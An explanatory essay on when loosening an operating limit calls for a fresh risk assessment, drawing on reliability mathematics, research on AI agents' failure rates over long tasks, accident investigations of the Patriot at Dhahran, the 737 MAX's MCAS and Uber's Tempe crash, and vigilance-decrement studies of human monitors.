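# When extending an autonomous operating limit needs a new risk assessment

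## What is an operating limit, and what does the risk assessment behind it assume?

An operating limit is a stated bound on the running time, authority, environment or level of supervision within which a person or system may operate. People and machines that do dangerous work usually have such limits. An airline pilot may stay on duty only so many hours, a nuclear reactor runs under a licence with an end date, and a company may cap how long an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) works alone before someone checks on it. Organisations often loosen these limits, mostly for understandable reasons such as better equipment, a clean record or the money the limit costs them. Any loosening, including a cut in supervision, is an extension. Each time, the organisation needs to settle whether the reasoning behind the old limit still holds for the new one.

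Suppose a chemical plant has a wheeled robot that drives along the pipes looking for leaks. The plant's safety engineers have cleared it to run indoors for four hours at a time while an operator watches the camera feed with a stop button in reach. They based that clearance on a risk assessment, a structured estimate of what can go wrong, how likely and how severe it is, and what prevents it. In a draft revision of ISO 12100, its general machinery-safety standard, the international standards body ISO (2025) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the draft, an assessment begins with the machine's limits: how people will use it, the space it needs, how long it and its parts will last, and other conditions such as weather. The current edition (ISO, 2010) has the same headings, and the revision was still a draft when BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery*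 (2026) appeared in July 2026. The engineers set the four-hour limit before they estimated the risk, so their estimate is for four-hour runs.

The operator and the switch in the robot's bumper are both mitigations, measures that the assessment assumes will prevent or limit harm. In more heavily regulated work, the assessment feeds into a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plants call their operating limits "operational limits and conditions". The IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) covers the operating organisation's responsibility for setting, modifying and documenting them.

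### Four kinds of extension

The simplest extension is a longer running time, such as eight hours instead of four. More authority would let the robot close a leaking valve that it could previously only report. A new environment might be the outdoor pipe rack, with rain and passing lorries. Less supervision might mean one operator for four robots, or an alarm instead of an operator.

It is useful to distinguish these because they affect different parts of the risk estimate. Extra hours give each hazard longer to develop. Extra authority mostly raises the severity of a mistake, since a wrongly closed valve can do more damage than a wrong report. A new place adds hazards that nobody listed, and reduced supervision weakens a mitigation. ISO's draft has no separate heading for supervision among the machine's limits, but covers it under operating modes and intervention procedures, and again under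 measures that reduce risk. That may be one reason why a cut in supervision can be mistaken for a staffing decision.

Real requests usually combine several kinds of extension. Suppose a manager asks for "eight hours, overnight". Only the running time changes on the form. But the day operator goes home at six, and the night operator also watches the control room. The hall lights go off, and the crew who would have freed a stuck robot have left. The request is therefore for longer running time, less supervision and a new environment. If the manager also asks for the robot to close valves because nobody will be there to do it, the request includes all four kinds.

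### What the four-hour estimate takes for granted

The engineers probably assumed a constant failure rate, meaning that the fourth hour is no more dangerous than the first. This is reasonable for much equipment. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the "bathtub curve" that engineers have repeatedly found for mechanical and electronic products. The failure rate starts high and falls, stays flat for a long period, then climbs as materials wear out. Most systems spend most of their lives in the flat period, but an extension can keep a system running past it, when failures become more frequent.

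This happens soonest with parts that have a limited service life. The robot's battery, brake pads and bearing grease each have a service interval, which somebody checked against a four-hour run. In a reactor, the equivalent parts include electrical components in hot or radioactive areas. EPRI's *Examples of TLAA Evaluations using 10 CFR 54.21(c)(1)* explains that their qualification depends on analyses of heat, radiation and repeated cycling over time.

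The estimate also relies on an alert monitor. Under ISO's draft, designers have to take fatigue into account, along with the "relatively low reliability" of measures that depend on training and organisation compared with proven technical ones. How much this matters shows up in a small sum. Say the robot develops a dangerous fault in 0.4% of four-hour runs and the operator misses one fault in ten. Harm then follows in 0.04% of runs. Double the fault probability and let a tired operator miss three in ten, and the figure is 0.24%, six times as high. With nobody watching it is 0.8%, which is twenty times the original. (These numbers are invented, but the multiplication is what a real assessment does.)

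Even an alert operator needs enough time to intervene. One of the factors in ISO's draft is how quickly a hazardous situation leads to harm, with "suddenly", "quickly" and "slowly" as the examples. A robot that moves slowly toward a ladder leaves the operator several seconds. A robot authorized to operate valves may leave none, because the harm begins with the command. In that case, an equally alert operator no longer mitigates the risk.

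The last assumption, that small errors do not build up, is the easiest to miss. Suppose the robot's estimate of its own position drifts by 2 centimetres an hour, and the tightest gap on its route leaves 10 centimetres of clearance. After four hours the estimate is off by 8 centimetres and the robot has touched nothing. Some time after the fifth hour, it hits a pipe. Doubling the collision count from the four-hour runs would predict no collisions in eight hours, because that count is zero. A Patriot missile battery failed in 1991 because a small clock error built up in the same way.

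Language models can also become less reliable as a task goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues had models carry out long chains of simple steps, looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the chain went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Showing a model less of its own history let it keep going for longer, but this works only when later steps don't need the omitted material. Prompting a model to check its own work did not fully fix the problem. Serval notes in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) that models in a "thinking" mode, which reason in writing before they answer, did not show this effect of past errors. So the assumption may hold for an agent in one configuration but not in another.

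### What doubling the run does to the risk

If a system has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, NIST's *Exponential* gives the probability of at least one failure in a run of T hours as 1 − e^(−λT). With λ at 0.001, that probability is 0.40% for a four-hour run and 0.80% for an eight-hour run. Doubling the run length only approximately doubles the risk. If the original risk is p, the new risk is exactly 2p − p², because a run that fails in both halves counts once. The p² correction is negligible when p is 0.4%, but when p is 50%, the doubled run has a 75% risk of failure rather than 100%.

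Suppose instead that the failure rate grows in proportion to running time, so that it is 0.0005 per hour after one hour and 0.001 after two. The accumulated risk is the area under a graph of failure rate against time. For a constant rate, this area is a rectangle, so doubling the running time doubles the risk. For a rate that grows this way, the area is a triangle, and doubling the running time quadruples the risk because the triangle becomes twice as wide and twice as tall.

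| Failure rate | Four-hour run | Eight-hour run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.001 per hour | 0.40% | 0.80% | 2 |
| Growing, 0.0005 × hours run | 0.40% | 1.59% | 4 |

Both rows are special cases of the Weibull model, which NIST describes as the natural extension of the constant-rate model. It has a "shape" parameter, and for small risks, doubling the length of the run multiplies the risk by 2 raised to the power of that shape. The risk therefore doubles with a shape of 1 (the constant rate), quadruples with a shape of 2 (the triangle), and would increase eightfold with a shape of 3.

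In the growing case, multiplying the old figure by four works only for someone who already knows the shape of the curve and knows that it holds past the fourth hour. The old figure, 0.40% in both rows, contains neither fact. With a constant rate, each new hour carries the same risk as the hours already assessed, so the old figure can be used for it. With any other curve, the answer depends on hours five to eight, and finding out about those hours requires some re-assessment. Logs of when past faults occurred would help with the first four hours, but a reliable robot produces few faults to log. NIST notes that a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative about the failure rate than a test of a thousand units with two failures.

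Researchers have debated whether an AI agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, an organisation that tests agents on tasks graded by how long they take a human. He found that a constant failure rate per human-minute fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. On that model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a given task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. In 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the data, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. If that is right, longer runs would add less risk than a constant failure rate predicts.

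*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves cannot support the conclusion. Even if each task has a constant failure rate, pooling easy and hard tasks makes the overall rate appear to fall, because the hard tasks tend to fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. The failure rate of a fleet of robots with a few badly assembled units could also appear to fall, even while every robot was wearing out.

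Zhao gets around this by comparing repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed at both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds at a single attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the agent should succeed at both short attempts more often than at the long one. In METR's public data, no model showed statistically clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the comparison pointed to a rising rate. The newer release is less clear, because none of the ten leading models showed the rise when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. This interpretation also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which is impossible to test with these data. Scaling an agent's one-hour failure figure up to two hours therefore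 does not yet seem justified.

### Full re-run, partial re-assessment and sign-off

The plant could respond to the request for eight hours with a full re-run, which repeats the entire assessment from the limits onward, or a partial re-assessment, which repeats only the parts whose assumptions the extension changes. A manager could also sign off the new limit without either.

US nuclear power provides the clearest legal model of partial re-assessment. In the licence-renewal rule, as published by eCFR, "time-limited aging analyses" are calculations that, among other things, consider ageing and depend on the length of the current licence, for example 40 years. An operator who wants to extend the licence must list these analyses. For each one, according to the text on FindLaw, the operator must show that it remains valid for the extra period, project it to the new end date, or show that the plant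 will manage the effects of ageing adequately. When the regulator issued the rule in the Federal Register (1995), it said the re-evaluation should focus on the same systems, structures or components as the original analyses.

The method applies fairly directly to the robot. The engineers search the file for every calculation that contains "four hours". The tyre calculation already covered ten hours, so it is still valid. They redo the motor-temperature calculation for eight hours. They choose to manage the position drift by having the robot correct its position against a wall marker every two hours. They don't reassess the hazard of trapping a finger in the camera arm, because it doesn't depend on the four-hour limit.

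The main weakness of this approach is that the list of assumptions may be incomplete. Under the nuclear rule, the licensee determines which analyses are relevant to safety (NRC, *Reactor License Renewal Safety*), and the list will omit any assumption that nobody wrote down. For example, no document at the plant mentions that a day crew was always around to free a stuck robot. If the file is thin, or a request combines so many kinds of extension that most entries change, a full re-run of the risk assessment may be necessary.

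Sign-off alone is sometimes enough. If the engineers had assessed ten hours of operation and the manager had chosen a four-hour limit to suit the shifts, extending it to eight hours stays within what they assessed. But someone has to check the assessment file to know that, and this check is already a small, partial re-assessment. Many industries do it routinely through change screening, a short test that decides whether a change needs a full re-assessment or outside approval.

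Organisations have decent reasons to avoid repeating a full risk assessment, including delay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fastest licence-renewal review ever, for the Robinson plant, took just under 12 months, according to the NRC. For another extension, the audit alone ran from June 2024 to March 2025, as the NRC records. The stakes are extreme for reactors, but a smaller firm may have only one or two people able to do the work, and they have other systems to look after. Delay can also add risk if a person has to inspect the pipes on foot until the robot's paperwork is done. And most of a full re-run will find nothing, because most of the old assessment is still true. Engineers who have seen several re-runs change no decision will reasonably doubt the value of the next one. But they cannot rely on an accident-free record instead, because ISO's draft warns against presuming low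 risk from an absence of accidents.

A full re-run of the risk assessment can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the example of a system whose makers claim a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per use. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of the claim and thinks that, if it is false, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The old habit of scaling the claimed figure when a limit is extended therefore seems of little use. Doubling the figure to two in a billion barely changes the bound, while an extension that cuts confidence in the claim from 99% to 95% multiplies the bound by five. Assessors would do better to re-examine the assumptions that the extension affects than to recalculate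 the claimed figure.

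## What has gone wrong when limits were stretched without a new assessment?

Three accidents show what can happen when people loosen a limit but keep relying on the old reasoning. In 1991 the US Army ran a missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, for far longer than its designers had expected. Boeing gave a piece of flight software on the 737 MAX about four times as much authority per activation. Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one. Official investigators have examined the records of all three, so it is fairly clear what people had assumed and who knew that the assumption no longer held.

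### Running time: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is an air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, it was designed for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. Its designers expected a battery to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the Army put batteries in mostly permanent positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles flying at about 3,750 mph. The batteries ran for longer at a time because they stayed in place, and GAO describes no decision to extend the running time.

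Long runs mattered because of how the computer handled time. After the radar detected an object, the computer predicted where a Scud would be a moment later, based on the missile's velocity and the time of the last radar detection. It then searched only a limited area around that point, called the "range gate", and treated the object as a Scud if it appeared there.

The system's clock counted whole tenths of a second from start-up, so one hour was 36,000 counts. To use that number in the prediction, the computer converted it to seconds, in effect multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits. That made each count about a ten-millionth of a second too short. The error was harmless for a single count, but it grew with every count after start-up,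 and GAO calculated how far it would move the range gate away from the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift grows at a constant rate, but the danger rises sharply once the shift is large enough that the radar searches the wrong part of the sky. Army officials told GAO that the system will not track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50% or more, which happens after about 20 hours. Until then, the battery can still follow the missile, though with less margin as the target moves off centre.

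The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which US commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was atypical, and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more. They wrote a software correction and released it on 16 February. But they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, although simple proportion gives a 50% shift after 20 hours.

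On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was coming. It did not define "very long", so crews could not tell from the message whether it meant ten hours or a month. Officials saw no need for more detail because they presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Four days later, Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud came in. The battery did not engage it, and the missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans, one day before the corrected software arrived.

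Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. It is unclear from GAO's account whether the battery would then have hit the Scud. Anyone reassessing the limit needed to find out how long crews were actually running their batteries and which calculations depended on the time since start-up. The project office already knew which calculations did, and could have asked the crews about their running times. By September 1991 the Army had also run an endurance test to check for other problems caused by long runs.

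### Authority: MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an update of a much older airliner, with larger engines that Boeing had to mount further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the air meets the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time.

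The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing changed the MCAS software. MCAS was originally designed to act only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

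That figure was per activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explained in its review of the aircraft that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If the sensor was stuck on a false high reading, MCAS would command another movement five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch. The movements therefore added up unless the pilots fully reversed each one. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

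Boeing revised its internal requirements sheet for MCAS to include the 2.5-degree figure on 30 March 2016, the day senior managers approved the redesign. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version during flight tests. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the expansion to low speeds, or some of the documents due under those plans, including the preliminary system safety assessment. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports a similar finding by the transport department's inspector general, that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the modifications, including the large increase in the software's power to lower the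 nose.

The FAA delegated approval of the final safety analyses. In November 2016 it accepted a new revision of the stabiliser analysis from Boeing but delegated its approval to Boeing's own certification unit. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a revision of the flight-control analysis that needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. FAA staff who looked back after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone.

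Knowledge of the change was similarly scattered. FAA employees who took part in flight tests knew about it, according to Courthouse News, but the engineers handling certification and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. MCAS had received little attention from the start. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that it took up two lines of text in 482 slides at a technical briefing in May 2012.

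Boeing thought one sensor was enough because its hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as serious enough to require a second. It assumed that pilots would see such an activation as "runaway trim", a familiar fault in which the stabiliser motor keeps running. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to presume that pilots would recognise that fault and deal with it within four seconds. In June 2016 Boeing's specialists considered a false sensor reading that set MCAS off repeatedly. They decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques, and the notes of their meeting record no need for a redesign.

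That reasoning depended heavily on the four-second figure, and there was little evidence for it. The international panel found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react while the other alarms set off by a failed sensor were also sounding. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, one test pilot dealt with the fault in about four seconds with a colleague's help, but another took more than ten and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing staff repeated this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company never passed it to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to. The safety assessment that Boeing submitted also left out the assumptions about pilot reaction, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight,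 urges further reform*.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process's limitations still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The senior Republicans on the House committee similarly said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA's process was followed, but that Boeing and the FAA both needed to re-evaluate the assumptions. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, so a change that Boeing did not flag got little attention.

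In 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by much less, a Boeing engineer asked whether trained pilots would react quickly enough or whether the company should assume that some would not. That was the right question, and a re-assessment in 2016 needed to ask it again for a movement of 2.5 degrees at low speed, with several alarms sounding and a second activation following the first. It also needed someone willing to doubt the four-second reaction time. The specialists who met that June took that figure for granted, and a longer meeting that did the same would probably have reached the same conclusion.

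After the crashes, the FAA required Boeing to ensure that safe flight after a stabiliser failure would no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors, act only once per event, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA put more than 60,000 hours of work into the process, but investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilot reaction times.

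### Supervision: Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how two people had divided the work in Uber's test cars until a few months before the collision. The person in the driver's seat watched the road, and the one in the passenger seat used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note anything unusual. During September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person,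 and that this was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road.

This was a reasonable argument about note-taking, but the second person had also helped watch the road and, according to the NTSB, reminded the driver of what the job was. A colleague in the next seat makes it harder for a driver to watch television on a phone. The tablet replaced neither function, and it occasionally gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road.

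Uber relied more heavily on an attentive operator because its engineers had weakened the other protections. They disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's own system waited one second before braking hard, because engineers worried about false alarms. If the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after that second, it would only sound an alert and begin to slow gradually.

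The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classed her as a bicycle for a while. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software also ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, waited out its one-second delay, and sounded the alert with 0.2 seconds left.

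The operator's phone was streaming a television show. A camera in the car showed her looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact, just before the sensors detected the pedestrian, and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash.

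The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. It found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a layer of protection. The group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations covered that role without experience in safety management, so nobody independent of operations had the job of questioning the operational decision to halve the crew.

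Uber had some evidence that operators were not always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, and retrained nine and dismissed nine. There may well have been more, because supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage, usually only after someone had reported a problem.

The operator was breaking a rule she had learned in training, but Uber already knew that some of its staff used their phones, and a risk assessment has to deal with the staff a company actually has. Someone reviewing the cut needed to ask what would stop the car if the only person in it looked away for six seconds. Very little would have stopped it, because the Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own braking was restricted. Volvo later simulated the crash with its standard system switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and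 slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had solved the radar problem, kept Volvo's system on and put the second person back.

### Why organisations drift

Most of the people in these cases had a sensible local reason for what they did. Safety researchers have two well-known accounts of how sensible decisions can add up to an unsafe one.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a pattern she called the normalisation of deviance. A team sees a result it did not expect from the design, investigates, finds a reason to tolerate it, and carries on. When nothing bad follows, the team comes to regard the anomaly as normal and judges the next, slightly larger anomaly against it.

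Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had expected hot gas never to damage the rings, but it did so on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the damage, decided that the rings had enough margin, and accepted more damage as the flights went on. On the eve of the Challenger launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting, but their managers overruled them. The engineers had struggled to prove that cold was the problem, partly because the discussion had centred on flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted flights without damage, and found that rings had been damaged on all four of the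 coldest launches but only three of the 20 warmer ones. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. They had re-assessed the rings repeatedly, but they were comparing each flight with the previous ones and no longer with the original design.

This fits the MCAS case quite well. Boeing's specialists treated each concern about the software as a small adjustment to something they had already accepted, and the notes of the June 2016 meeting describe the changes as minimal and rule out more flight testing. It also suggests that re-assessment can fail if it starts from the last extension. Four successive increases of 20% roughly double a limit, yet each looks modest compared with the limit before it.

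In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more mechanical account, picturing an organisation's everyday work as a point moving inside a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the organisation goes broke, beyond another the staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers move the point away from the first edge by cutting costs, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to bring it closer to the third. People notice money and exhaustion every day, but they may not find out where the third edge is until they have crossed it. Several layers of protection can make that edge even harder to see, because removing one has no visible effect as long as the others work.

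At Uber, some engineers switched off the Volvo's braking to avoid interference, others delayed Uber's own braking to avoid false alarms, and the company removed an operator to run more cars. Each decision was tolerable if the remaining protections held, but all of them relied on the same person in the driver's seat. Cost pressure at Boeing is documented. Managers wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and employees wrote in 2013 that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and called it new.

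Neither account explains Dhahran well. GAO reports no pressure to save money there, and only two weeks passed between the Israeli data and the Scud strike. The officials in Alabama did not know about the 100-hour runs, so they could not have grown used to them. They had guessed what crews overseas were doing and did not check, which is probably a more common failure than drift.

Both theories are also much easier to apply after an accident than before, because nearly every organisation cuts costs and tolerates some anomalies. If the Tempe crash had not happened, Uber's move to one operator might now look like good management, and no one could have used Rasmussen's diagram to work out how close the company was to the limit of safe operation.

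### What three accidents can prove

The same problem affects the cases themselves. These three are included because they ended in accidents, which investigators write about at length. Extensions that cause no trouble go unreported, and there must be many of them.

Accident reports alone can mislead readers about whether re-assessment helps. Suppose organisations extend 10,000 limits, re-assessing the risk in 1,000 cases and simply signing off the other 9,000. Suppose also that re-assessment makes no difference, so that one extension in 1,000 leads to an accident either way. About nine of the ten accidents will follow a sign-off, because nine in ten extensions were signed off. Someone who reads only the accident reports could wrongly blame the lack of re-assessment. To learn whether re-assessment helps, one would have to compare accident rates in the two groups, which requires a count of the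 extensions that went fine.

Looking back at warnings introduces the same bias, because a reader who knows the outcome will pick out the few that came true. Each of these organisations had information beforehand that now looks damning: the Israeli data, the ten-second simulator run and the 18 phone users. But large engineering projects produce worrying emails all the time, and most lead to nothing.

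How much this weakens the argument depends on the case. It barely weakens the Patriot case, because the clock error was certain to build up in any battery that ran long enough. Anyone could have calculated the 20-hour figure on 11 February without knowing what would happen on the 25th. The evidence on MCAS is also fairly strong. Two new aircraft crashed within five months through the same mechanism, which would be very unlikely if the design had been sound. The FAA's engineers later traced the fault through the software step by step.

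Of the three cases, Tempe is the weakest evidence about the extension itself. It was one crash, on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, and human drivers kill pedestrians too. A single death cannot show that testing with one operator was more dangerous than testing with two, since the second operator might have been typing on a laptop just before the crash. The NTSB's evidence does establish that the car depended almost entirely on one person's attention, and that Uber had the means to find out how poor that attention was.

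The three accidents therefore cannot show how often an unassessed extension ends in disaster, and the rate could be very low. They are better evidence of how it happens. In each, the extension put more strain on the assumption that failed, and someone in the organisation could have tested that assumption at modest cost before anyone died. To estimate the rate, organisations would need to log every extension when they make it, note whether they re-assessed the risk, and report the outcome even when nothing happens.

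## How does human monitoring decline over time?

Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, but even people who try hard to keep watching miss more as time goes on. The Royal Air Force had this problem during the Second World War, when its radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, the observers were extensively trained and highly motivated, yet they overlooked more blips the longer they watched. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

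### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's simple imitation of the job. A 6-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

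Mackworth published the results in 1948. According to the National Academies chapter, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered fully. The decline in detecting rare signals as time on watch increases is now called the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also tried giving people something else to attend to. One group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply after an hour, when they received a single message telling them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals at that point, but this made no difference to their performance.

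### How large the decline is, and how fast

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals on common graphs. For signals that stay still, such as a spot of light, the decline in performance was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger decline for moving or changing signals to tired eyes. The National Academies chapter cites later work by Teichner in which at least half the decline came in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within a few minutes.

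If most of the decline in monitoring happens by minute 35, a four-hour limit on a watch does little to prevent it. The operator of the chemical plant's robot would spend most of a four-hour run on the flat part of the curve, and extending the run to eight hours would add more time there. But the experiments behind the curve lasted a few hours at most, so they don't show what happens in hours five to eight, when ordinary tiredness also sets in.

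The type of task also matters. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals from the start. When Jerison had people watch three displays instead of one, the decline was much steeper. The National Academies chapter leaves this conflict unresolved.

### Failing to see a fault, or failing to report it

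A hit is a real fault that the monitor reports, a miss is one the monitor doesn't report, and a false alarm is a report when nothing is wrong. Most early researchers recorded mainly hits. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the hit rate can fall for two reasons. The monitor may have become worse at telling faults from normal events (a loss of sensitivity), or may require stronger evidence before reporting anything (a stricter criterion).

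Signal detection theory separates the two by also using false alarms. It assumes that normal events and faults each produce impressions in the monitor's mind that follow a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. The invented figures below show how two operators can miss the same share of faults for different reasons.

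| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

A manager could help the operator with the strict criterion by asking for reports of doubtful cases and accepting more false alarms. This would not restore the other operator's sensitivity, but a rest or a clearer display might.

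Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether monitors become less sensitive to signals or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. In 1977 Swets, who helped to develop signal detection theory, concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter and that this often explained the entire decline. When sensitivity did fall, it fell by about 20%. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. The average effect size was 0.71, which means the drop was about 0.7 times the typical random variation in the scores.

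Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss could be an illusion. Many participants make almost no false alarms even at the start, so that number can barely fall. When their criterion becomes stricter, only their hits fall, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. To test this, Thomson's team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words, and included the names of some animals without four legs to provoke more false alarms. When they calculated sensitivity from only the targets and these lures, it held steady even though the criterion became stricter.

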